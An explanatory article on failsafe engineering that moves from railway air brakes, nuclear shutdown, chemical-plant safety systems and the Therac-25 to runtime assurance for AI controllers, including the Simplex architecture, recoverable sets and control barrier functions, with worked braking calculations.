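# Failsafe design for AI systems, compared with hardware security, software security and encryption

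## What is a failsafe?

A failsafe is a mechanism that brings a system to a safe state when part of it fails. Engineers fitted failsafes to trains, boilers and lifts long before computers existed, and developers now fit them to systems that contain AI. The railway air brake is a good example of how a failsafe works.

In 1869 George Westinghouse patented a train brake that ran on compressed air. A compressor on the locomotive sent air down a pipe to a cylinder under each carriage, and the air pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. Railway engineers call this arrangement straight air. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train lost its brakes, and the driver might not find out until he tried to stop.

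Westinghouse then reversed the arrangement, so that air pressure holds the brakes off and a loss of pressure puts them on. His October 1873 patent, *Improvement in steam and air brakes*, describes the valve that makes this possible. Each carriage has its own tank of compressed air and a small box containing three valves on a single stem. While the pipe is full, its pressure pushes the stem one way. Air fills the tank, and the brake cylinder is open to the atmosphere, so the brakes are off. When the pipe loses pressure, the air in the tank pushes the stem the other way. This shuts the connection to the pipe and the cylinder's outlet, and lets the stored air into the cylinder, which puts the brakes on.

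A driver applies the brake by letting air out of the pipe. The brake also comes on without the driver if the pipe breaks, or if a carriage comes loose or leaves the rails. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) explains that railway engineers considered the brake failsafe because even a train that breaks in two will stop.

### The parts of a failsafe

Like the brake, any failsafe needs five elements in some form: a safe state, a way to detect failure, a trigger, an action that works without the failed part, and a rule for restarting.

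A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay without causing the harm in question. For a train, it is standing still with the brakes on. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, from the glossary of the International Association of Drilling Contractors, adds that some states are safer than others, that some last only while something keeps controlling the process, and that a state that is safe in one respect can make a different accident more likely. For example, when a train's air brakes make an emergency stop, they may lock the wheels of an empty freight wagon. The sliding wears the wheels flat and overheats them, and an overheated wheel can crack and derail the train.

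The brake needs no separate sensor to detect a fault. Pressure in the pipe indicates the condition of the whole train, because most things that pull a train apart also break the pipe. However, modern versions of the valve respond to how fast the pressure falls. A controlled fall produces ordinary braking and a sudden one produces an emergency stop, so a slow leak can empty the pipe without setting off the emergency brake. This was part of what went wrong in 2013 at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a parked oil train with no compressor running lost its air and rolled away. Engineering LibreTexts' *Tolerating Active Faults*, a textbook chapter by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek, makes the general point that a design can cope with a fault only if its designer anticipated it and the system detects it.

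The trigger turns a detected fault into action. In the brake, the same moving stem detects the fault and triggers the response, so little can go wrong between the two steps. Most later failsafes use a sensor, and somebody has to choose the reading at which the system should act. A setting that is too sensitive causes false trips, which are activations when nothing dangerous is happening, while one that is too lax misses real demands, the occasions when the failsafe is needed. Speed also matters. On a 100-car freight train, the drop in pressure from a burst hose at the front takes time to reach the rear, and if the front cars brake hard well before the rear ones, the rear of the train runs into the front. Later valves shorten the delay by venting the pipe at each car, so that each valve that trips helps to trip the next.

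Once triggered, a failsafe must not depend on the part that has just failed. Each carriage already holds the air that stops it, so the brake needs nothing from the locomotive, the pipe or the driver. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines a failsafe as a system in which the failure itself sets off the protection. Late nineteenth-century railway signals worked the same way, showing "stop" if a wire broke. Redundancy alone is weaker because a spare part makes total failure less likely but doesn't determine what happens if the spare fails too.

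The stored air can run out if a driver brakes several times in quick succession, because the tanks empty faster than the pipe can refill them. A full recharge on a long train can take eight to ten minutes. If this happens on a downhill stretch, the train may run away. When a failsafe has its own supply of energy, its operators also have to check that supply.

Restarting gets less attention than the other parts of a failsafe, but it causes its own accidents. The air brake releases only when pressure in the pipe rises above the pressure in the tank again, which cannot happen until someone has repaired the hose. An electronic system has no such physical constraint and could restart as soon as a reading looks normal, even if the original fault remains. Designers therefore often require a person to find the cause and reset the system by hand.

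### Failing safe, failing secure and carrying on

The right response to a failure depends on which harm matters most. Some electric door locks need current to stay locked, so in a power cut the door opens freely and people can escape a burning building. Others need current to unlock, so a power cut leaves the door shut, which is what a bank wants for its vault. The vault's lock is fail-secure, which means that a failure keeps the assets protected even if people lose access or service. Manufacturers can build the same electrically driven bolt to work either way.

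The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* and *fail secure* separately in its glossary. A system that fails safe ends its functions in a way that prevents damage to data, property and life, although the failure "still might cause a security compromise". A system that fails secure instead prevents the loss of a secure state, although the failure "still might cause damage".

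Stopping some systems is dangerous. Air traffic controllers, for example, cannot safely switch off their system while aircraft are in the air. Such a system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. A fail-operational door lock would have a battery so that it could keep reading badges and admitting authorized people during a power cut.

Graceful degradation is a compromise between stopping and carrying on in full, in which a system gives up some functions in a planned way and keeps the essential ones. A door lock with a weak battery might keep opening for the badges in its memory but stop recording who came in. NIST's term *fail soft* covers this case, and NIST defines it as selectively ending the affected functions that are not essential. Engineering LibreTexts gives the examples of an aircraft with three engines, which can fly on after losing one, though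 more slowly and with less ability to manoeuvre, and a file system spread over five disks, which still provides 80% of its data when one disk fails.

These terms overlap more than the glossaries suggest. Under NIST's definition, a failsafe ends the system's functions. Saltzer and Kaashoek's *Glossary* (2009) describes a failsafe design as one that detects incorrect values and replaces them with values known to let the system continue safely, even if they are not correct. Their textbook gives the example of a traffic light controller that finds a fault in its own sequence and switches to blinking red in all directions. The controller has stopped directing traffic, but the lights still work and drivers know what to do. Electropedia's definition of *fail-safe* (2017) covers both cases, since it requires only that the system be "able to enter or remain in a safe state". This wider sense is more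 useful for AI, where switching everything off is only one option.

Many engineers write "fail-open" and "fail-closed" instead, but these terms cause confusion because an open valve lets fluid through, while an open circuit stops the current. For firewalls, which filter the traffic on a computer network, the terms have the same sense as for valves. A firewall that fails open lets all traffic through, and one that fails closed blocks it all. An electrician could therefore think that a firewall that had failed open had cut off the network.

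The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" don't indicate which result is safe. The relief valve on a pressure tank should fail open, while the fuel valve on a burner should fail closed. A firewall in front of a payroll database should probably fail closed, but the choice is harder for one between a patient's heart monitor and the nurses' station. It is clearer to name what will pass and what will stop after a failure.

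### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability means that a system rarely fails. Safety means that its failure does no harm. Security means that an adversary cannot make it do harm or leak information. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, although people often use the words as if the properties always occurred together.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on building systems with machine learning, uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and explode more violently. The thicker walls therefore make the tank more reliable but not safer, and it isn't secure either if it stands in an open yard with an unlocked tap. A relief valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs does more for safety, and allows the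 walls to be thinner and less reliable.

A traffic light controller that breaks down every week and goes to blinking red each time is safe but unreliable. It is also insecure if a vandal can open the cabinet and turn every light green. A vault whose lock often jams shut is secure but neither safe nor reliable, because it keeps thieves out but can trap a clerk inside.

Security differs from the other two properties because it must withstand deliberate attack, a distinction Saltzer and Schroeder drew in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They grouped violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the unauthorised denial of its use. A secure system has to prevent all of these, and this negative requirement is hard to prove because the designer must show that no threat has gone unanticipated. The designer of a failsafe also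 works from a list of anticipated faults, but attackers search for whatever the list left out, which a worn hose cannot do. For the same reason, Saltzer and Schroeder refused to count features that only prevent mistakes as security.

### The meaning of "fail-safe defaults"

In the same 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. They called one of them "fail-safe defaults", which they traced to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a computer refuses access unless a rule expressly permits it, rather than allowing access unless a rule forbids it.

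"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that systems should deny access by default because designers make mistakes. In a large system, somebody will forget to think about some of the files. If access requires permission, a forgotten file stays inaccessible. A programming error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, and someone fixes it. An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, which can go unnoticed for a long time because everything appears to work in normal use.

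The automatic air brake similarly replaces a hidden fault with a nuisance that people notice at once. A split hose on a straight-air train could go unnoticed until the driver needed to stop, but with an automatic brake it stops the train immediately.

But the two ideas differ in other respects. A "fail-safe default" applies to every request for access, even when all the components are working. It also assumes that refusal is safe, which is reasonable when the danger is that somebody's files will be exposed, but not when the request is to open a cooling valve or a fire door. In today's terms, the principle is closer to fail-secure, which Saltzer and Kaashoek define as failsafe design applied to the protection of information, meaning that a failure must not allow unauthorised access.

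Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates the principle with an alarmed emergency exit in a shop. Outsiders cannot come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. The door is both secure and safe because it treats the two directions differently. Many systems cannot separate the people they should stop from the people they should let through as easily, and in those systems the safe default conflicts with the secure one.

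### Why AI strains the concept

A valve can respond to a burst hose because the hose loses pressure. A learned component, meaning a model whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, can fail while appearing to work. *Safety* gives the example of a model that detects stop signs well until the light is poor, the sensor ages or the image is slightly rotated. In one deliberate attack, a few small stickers made such a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The wrong answer has the same form as a right one and may contain no sign of a fault. Saltzer and Kaashoek's textbook uses the term fail-fast for a component that reports at its interface that something has gone wrong, which a learned model is not guaranteed to do.

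Checking the model's output from outside is difficult too, because there is often no specification to check it against. Programmers can usually state what a sorting routine should do, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, which is why developers use machine learning for that task. *Safety* advises treating every model as an unreliable component, however accurate it becomes, and designing the surrounding system to prevent the model's mistakes from causing accidents, much as the relief valve protects the gas tank.

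A failsafe requires a known safe state, which is a second difficulty for AI because stopping is not always safe. Westinghouse knew before he designed his valve that a stopped train was the safe state. A delivery robot that stops on the pavement is probably safe, but one that stops halfway across a road is not. Software that recommends radiation doses can withhold a recommendation for an hour without much harm, but not for a whole course of treatment. An AI agent that halts while moving a company's records may leave half of them in the old system and half in the new, with neither set usable.

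## How have failsafes worked in established engineering?

Railways, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and medical devices relied on failsafes long before they used machine learning, and investigators have studied many of the failures closely. The record is biased toward failures, because an accident leads to a long report while a failsafe that works may lead only to a line in a maintenance log. It is therefore better evidence of how failsafes fail than of how often they do.

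### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked an oil train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes three sets of brakes on the train. The automatic brake is the modern form of Westinghouse's brake and works on every car. The independent brake works only on the locomotives and pushes air directly into their brake cylinders, as the old straight-air brake did. The hand brakes need no air, because a person tightens each one by turning a wheel.

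The driver left the independent brake on, released the automatic brake and set seven hand brakes. One of the seven probably had no effect because of a worn valve on one locomotive. The railway required at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length and told crews not to rely on the air brakes for parking. It also required them to test whether the hand brakes could hold the train by themselves. The driver ran this test with the independent brake still on, and that brake could hold the train alone, so the test would have passed even if the hand brakes were too weak. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes.

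Soon after the driver left, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions required. The driver had already shut down the other four locomotives, so no compressor was running, and the brake system began to lose air at about one pound per square inch (psi) each minute.

This leak was too slow to set off the automatic brake, and the independent brake grew weaker as it lost air. Investigators later lowered the pressure on a test car by 80 psi over 75 minutes, and its brakes never came on.

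The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied about 48,600 pounds and the independent brake, at full pressure, about 215,500. By just before 1 a.m. the pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders had fallen from about 70 psi to 27, which cut the independent brake's contribution to about 97,400 pounds. The total was then about 146,000 pounds, slightly too little, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fires and explosions killed 47 people.

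The lead locomotive also had a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm and then applies the automatic brakes if the driver stops responding. Cutting power to such a device usually applies the brakes too. But this one drew power directly from the battery, so it stayed on when the firefighters switched off the breakers, and the brakes on the tank cars stayed off. If the device had tripped, the automatic brakes would have come on an hour before the train moved.

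Automatic air brakes work well when a moving train breaks apart, but a slow leak can take a parked train out of its safe state without anything breaking. After the accident, the Board recommended that Canadian railways add physical defences against runaways. Its report describes one device, a clamp that fastens the locomotive's brake hose to the rail so that any movement pulls the hose loose and triggers the emergency brakes. However, this might have acted too late at Nantes, because the brake pipe held only 32 psi when the train began to move and, according to the report, an emergency application is unreliable below 40 psi. Electronically controlled brakes would have suited this case better, since they come on whenever the pressure drops below 50 psi, even if it drops slowly.

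### Reactor shutdown and Fukushima

Operators shut down a nuclear reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In many pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so they drop in if the power fails. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan were of a different type, in which the rods enter from below. Water stored under pressure pushes them up, much as the air in each carriage's tank applies a train's brakes.

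A large earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, while Units 1 to 3 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, all the control rods went in automatically. The plant lost its outside power supply, but its emergency diesel generators started automatically and cooling continued. According to lecture material from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, every running reactor at the four other nuclear plants along the coast also shut down safely. The shutdown failsafe therefore worked on every running reactor at the five plants.

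However, a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material built up in the fuel keeps decaying. This decay heat starts at several per cent of full power and takes days to fall to a small fraction of that. The fuel melts unless something removes this heat, so a reactor is safe only if it is both shut down and cooled. At Fukushima, the control rods could be inserted without electricity, but cooling the fuel for long required it.

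The tsunami then overran the 5.7-metre sea wall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that the flood left the site with one working emergency diesel generator and that the plant could no longer cool its reactors. The cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated, their fuel melted, and the accident breached all three containment vessels.

A nuclear plant has several backup generators so that one can fail to start without causing an accident. At Fukushima, the 2011 tsunami disabled nearly all of them, along with the seawater pumps that the cooling system needed. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts together.

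### Safety systems in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have a standard way to estimate how much a common cause matters. They apply it to the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from those that run the plant day to day. This system shuts the process down only when a reading passes a set limit.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, works through a typical system that protects against high pressure. Three transmitters measure the pressure, and the system shuts off the flow when at least two of them read too high, so a single faulty transmitter can neither cause a false shutdown nor prevent a necessary one. To stop the flow, the system closes two valves, either of which can stop it alone.

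Designers usually wire these systems so that a loss of power trips them. An electric current operates a small valve that keeps compressed air on the main valve, holding it open against a spring. If the current stops for any reason, the air escapes and the spring closes the main valve. A cut cable therefore stops production rather than leaving the plant running without protection.

Other faults stay hidden until the system is tested or needed. A valve that has rusted open, for example, looks the same as one that is open because the plant is running normally. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, accounts for such failures in its safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade a system by how often it would fail when needed.

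| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For example, suppose that one channel, meaning a complete path from sensor to valve, has 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures an hour, or about one every 114 years. Technicians test it once a year, which is every 8,760 hours, and repair any fault they find. A fault can appear at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year, or 4,380 hours. If the repair time is short enough to ignore, the probability that the channel is out of action when a demand comes is the failure rate multiplied by this hidden time:

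10⁻⁶ × 4,380 ≈ 0.0044

The channel therefore fails on about 4.4 in 1,000 demands, which is within the range for SIL 2.

With a second channel, the system fails only if both channels are out of action at once. If their faults are independent, the formula in the standard reduces to:

(10⁻⁶ × 8,760)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.000026

This is about 2.6 in 100,000, which is within the range for SIL 4. It is slightly worse than the square of the single-channel figure, which would be 1.9 in 100,000, because each channel is most likely to be broken just before the annual test, so their periods of highest risk coincide.

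Real channels share some causes of failure. The same corrosive fluid can attack both valves, or the same technician can set both sensors wrongly. Suppose that 5% of faults disable both channels together. A second channel gives no protection against these faults, so they add 5% of the single-channel figure, or about 2.2 in 10,000. The remaining 95% add about 2.3 in 100,000. The total is about 2.4 in 10,000, which is nine times the figure for independent channels and drops the system to SIL 3.

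Adding a third channel would hardly help if the same 5% of faults disabled all three, because the system would still fail on about 2.2 in 10,000 demands. Testing the two channels every six months would help more, lowering the failure rate to about 1.2 in 10,000, because a shared fault would stay hidden for half as long. The same reasoning applies to any pair of safeguards, including two AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

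The result depends heavily on the common-cause share, an estimate that may have had little study. The 61508 Association notes that engineers typically take the most cautious value without a proper evaluation. In its pressure example, it assumes a common-cause share of 10% for the valves. The two valves then account for about three-quarters of the whole system's probability of failure, while the electronic logic accounts for less than 1%.

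The calculation also covers only random hardware failures. It leaves out deliberate attacks and design errors, including software errors, which are present in every copy of a program from the start.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No authority officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson's account in *Medical Devices* relies on lawsuits, government records and correspondence.

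The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter evened out and weakened the resulting X-rays. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the patient could receive a huge dose.

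An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software for many of the checks. The Therac-20's software contained related errors, but nobody recognised them until after the Therac-25 accidents because the interlocks had prevented any injuries. The two machines had similar software faults, and only the one with fewer hardware protections hurt people, which is strong evidence that the interlocks worked.

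In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received far less than his prescribed dose. The clinic's manuals did not explain the code. The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed. The patient died five months later.

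The Therac-25 did stop itself, but the dose it displayed was too low. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that the intense beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the radiation. The machine was also too easy to restart, because after a "treatment pause" an operator could resume with one key up to five times before a full reset was required.

Frequent stops had taught operators to use that key. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most malfunctions did not involve patient safety. Leveson describes an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in which the operator pressed the key four times after the first attempt because the display kept showing that the patient had received no dose. False trips can therefore make a failsafe dangerous, because people learn to override it.

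AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. Leveson and Turner warn that such analyses exclude whatever is hard to quantify, even though it may matter more than what they include. The warning also applies to a safety integrity level based only on hardware failure rates.

In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and told AECL to correct the software and add a hardware interlock to the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. The circuit responds to the radiation itself, so it can protect the patient from a software error that nobody has found yet.

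Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Many industries removed them anyway. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Insulin pumps and other closed-loop devices

Switching off a radiotherapy beam is safe, at least for a while, but many other medical devices can't be made safe just by switching them off. For example, an automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose to match. If the sensor fails, the pump might deliver too much insulin and cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. Stopping the pump is also dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin.

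When automated insulin pumps can't rely on the glucose sensor, they commonly alert the patient and return to a rate that the patient and a clinician chose in advance. This preset rate is a worse treatment than automated dosing because it can't respond to a meal or to exercise, but it doesn't depend on the sensor, and the patient already knows roughly what it does.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust a treatment based on sensor readings, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. This non-binding guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault, and recommends that manufacturers describe every fallback mode when they apply to sell a device. The FDA notes that the same precautions are not safe for every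 patient or setting. For example, a nurse in intensive care can respond to an alarm within moments, but a patient asleep at home may not hear it.

A device can switch to a fallback only when it detects a fault. The FDA therefore says that some devices may need to monitor their sensors for faults and gradual drift, and to switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. Detection is harder when the sensor measures a substitute for the quantity that matters. For example, a device that gives oxygen to newborns may have to use a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from outside the body. The FDA recommends that manufacturers establish how closely the substitute measurement agrees with the quantity it stands for across the device's intended patients.

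The fallback is often a person, who may be poorly prepared to take over. The FDA warns that people who use automated devices may monitor them less, trust them too much and lose the skill to make decisions themselves. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters a fallback mode. The FDA's guidance leaves most questions about machine learning unanswered, and the agency advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with it individually.

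### Conditions for a working failsafe

The failsafes in these fields worked when their designers knew what the safe state was and how long it would last. A closed valve can stay closed without air or electricity. The train at Nantes stayed in its safe state for only an hour after its last engine stopped, and the reactors at Fukushima needed cooling for far longer than their backup power survived. A supply of air, electricity or insulin is part of the failsafe if the safe state depends on it.

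Physical independence was the second condition. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if engineers can show that it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer. Several of the systems described here would fail this test. The automatic and independent brakes at Nantes drew their air from the same compressors. In the Therac-25, the computer that positioned the turntable also checked its position. The Therac-20's mechanical interlocks did not rely on the computer, and they protected patients from errors that nobody knew about.

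The third condition was regular testing, and a test has to check the failsafe on its own. The brake test at Nantes did not do this, because the independent brake was holding the train. Investigators found that on five of the eight locomotives they tested, the brakes did not apply when the power was cut. No rule required the vigilance device to respond to a loss of power, so workshops did not have to check that it did.

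Inspections can also miss the faults they are meant to find. Less than six months before the Lac-Mégantic accident, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Defective brakes, inadequate inspections led to freight train runaway in northern Quebec* (2013) reported that standard inspections had missed the defective brakes on an iron ore train. The driver stopped the train on a steep slope with the emergency brakes and secured it with the hand brakes, but it began to move again an hour later.

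Safety equipment gives less protection when routine tests miss some of its faults. In an example from the 61508 Association, technicians test a valve by closing it, timing it and inspecting it, but they don't check whether it leaks when shut, and leaks account for 15% of the valve's failures. A fault that the test misses remains until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. With perfect tests, the pressure system in this example would reduce risk by a factor of 717. The factor falls to 295 after allowing for the faults that tests of the valves, sensors and logic would miss.

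## How is a failsafe built around an AI component?

The pressure system in a chemical plant closes its valves when the pressure gets too high, whatever the cause. Runtime assurance is an architecture that applies the same idea to AI, using a runtime monitor and a trusted fallback to limit what an untrusted controller can do. Engineers have to show that the monitor and the fallback work, but not that the AI does.

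### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running.

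*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if they surround it with checks. A small piece of verified software lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. It then reads through the result once to confirm that the items are in order, and a timer limits the fast program's running time. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

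Commands to a physical machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. But Sha points out that even a wrong command is safe if it leaves the machine in a state that the backup can still handle. Simplex therefore has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and complex, and whose backup uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

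The backup has to be simple because complexity causes bugs. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about the 2001 article, describes Sha's model, in which a program's failure rate rises in proportion to its complexity and falls in proportion to the effort spent on it. Suppose one team can write a complex controller that works 90% of the time. If three teams split the same budget, each program has three times the failure rate and works 73% of the time. Running all three and taking a majority vote raises this to 82%, which is still worse than the single program.

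Now suppose that half the budget goes to the complex controller and half to a backup that is a tenth as complex. The controller works 81% of the time and the backup 98%. If a perfect check switches to the backup whenever the controller fails, the pair works 99.6% of the time. This figure also assumes that the two programs fail independently, and Sha acknowledged that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Even so, the model shows why a simple backup can be a better use of money than several complex ones. The 2001 article already suggested that designers could put neural networks on the untrusted side.

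Sha lists three properties engineers need to verify. The untrusted software must be unable to corrupt the backup or the software that switches to it. The backup must run on time. The backup must also work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed could occur.

### The recoverable set

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against collisions, but nothing can stop it in time.

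The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, so it leaves out states like this one. The set depends on the backup, so a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

For some machines, engineers can calculate the set in advance. They write down the machine's limits, such as its maximum engine speed, then look for a quantity that always falls while the backup is in control, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy through friction. This quantity is called a Lyapunov function. If the machine starts in a region where the function is below a certain value, the backup will keep it there. As Foo explains, Sha's method is to look for the largest such region that fits within the machine's limits.

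At each check, the monitor reads the current state and works out the worst state that any command from the AI could produce before the next check. If that state is still in the recoverable set, meaning the backup could recover from it, the AI's command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

A system that starts inside the recoverable set will therefore stay inside it. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would apply equally to a neural network, a human operator or a random number generator. For the same reason, engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time a developer retrains the AI. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

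### A worked example

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The control cycle lasts 0.5 seconds. The car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and the backup only brakes, as hard as it can.

In the worst case, the AI accelerates for the whole of the next cycle. The car would then cover:

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

Its speed would rise to 21 m/s, and from that speed it needs this distance to stop:

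21² ÷ (2 × 6) = 36.75 m

The total is 47 m, so the monitor must brake once the gap is below about 47 m. If the gap is 48 m, the AI can keep control for another half-second, because even if it accelerates as hard as possible, the backup can still stop the car one metre short of the obstacle.

The monitor could be less cautious if it checked the AI's actual command instead of assuming the worst possible one. For example, if the AI commanded a steady speed, the monitor could wait until the gap was about 43 m before intervening. Sha's 2008 paper describes this version, in which the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others.

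The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. Suppose it brakes for one cycle from just under 47 m. The speed drops to 17 m/s and the gap to about 38 m, which is just above the limit of about 36 m for that speed. If the monitor returned control immediately, the AI could accelerate again and the monitor would have to brake again half a second later. The car would lurch towards the obstacle without hitting it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out equipment and alarm passengers. To avoid it, designers can latch the backup, so that it keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a complete stop or a reset by a person.

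All of these distances assume a dry road. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor would still start braking at 47 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at this speed:

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 47) ≈ 11 m/s

Even when the monitor, the switch and the backup all work as designed, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of road friction as a fault that changes what the car can do, without necessarily changing which positions are safe.

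If designers always assumed a wet road, the limit would be about 84 m, and the car would brake 37 m earlier than it needed to on dry days. Designers could instead monitor for signs that their assumptions have failed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) added an "uncertainty monitor" that can trigger the backup separately from the usual limit, and reported that their design handles a class of physical failures as well as software ones. But there may be little sign that a road is slippery until the car brakes.

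The example also assumes that the monitor measures the gap correctly. If the sensor read 5 m too long, the car could hit the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s even on a dry road. This assumption matters particularly when a learned model estimates the distance from camera images, because the monitor then relies on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a learned component can share faults, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

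### Correcting a command

A monitor can filter the AI's commands instead of replacing the AI, changing each command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Control barrier functions are a common way to do this.

A control barrier function measures how far the system is from the edge of the recoverable set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. For the car on a dry road, a suitable function is the spare distance, which is the gap minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 33.3 m, so a gap of 53.3 m leaves 20 m to spare.

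The filter limits how fast the spare distance can shrink. If *h* is the spare distance, the usual condition is:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The designers choose *α*. If it is 1 per second, a spare distance of 20 m can shrink by at most 20 m per second, and one of 10 m by at most 10 m per second. At a steady speed of 20 m/s, the spare distance shrinks by 20 m per second. Under full braking it doesn't shrink at all, because the stopping distance falls as quickly as the gap does.

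| Gap at 20 m/s | Spare distance | Commands the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m or more | 26.7 m or more | Any command |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | A steady speed or any braking |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | Braking at 3 m/s² or harder |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

These figures assume that the filter acts continuously rather than every half-second. If the AI issues a command the filter doesn't allow, the filter substitutes the closest allowed command. It therefore intervenes earlier than the switch in the worked example, but more gently. A larger *α* would let the car get closer before slowing down, but the car would then have to brake harder. Hobbs and colleagues note that this kind of filter avoids chatter but generally needs more computing power than a simple switch.

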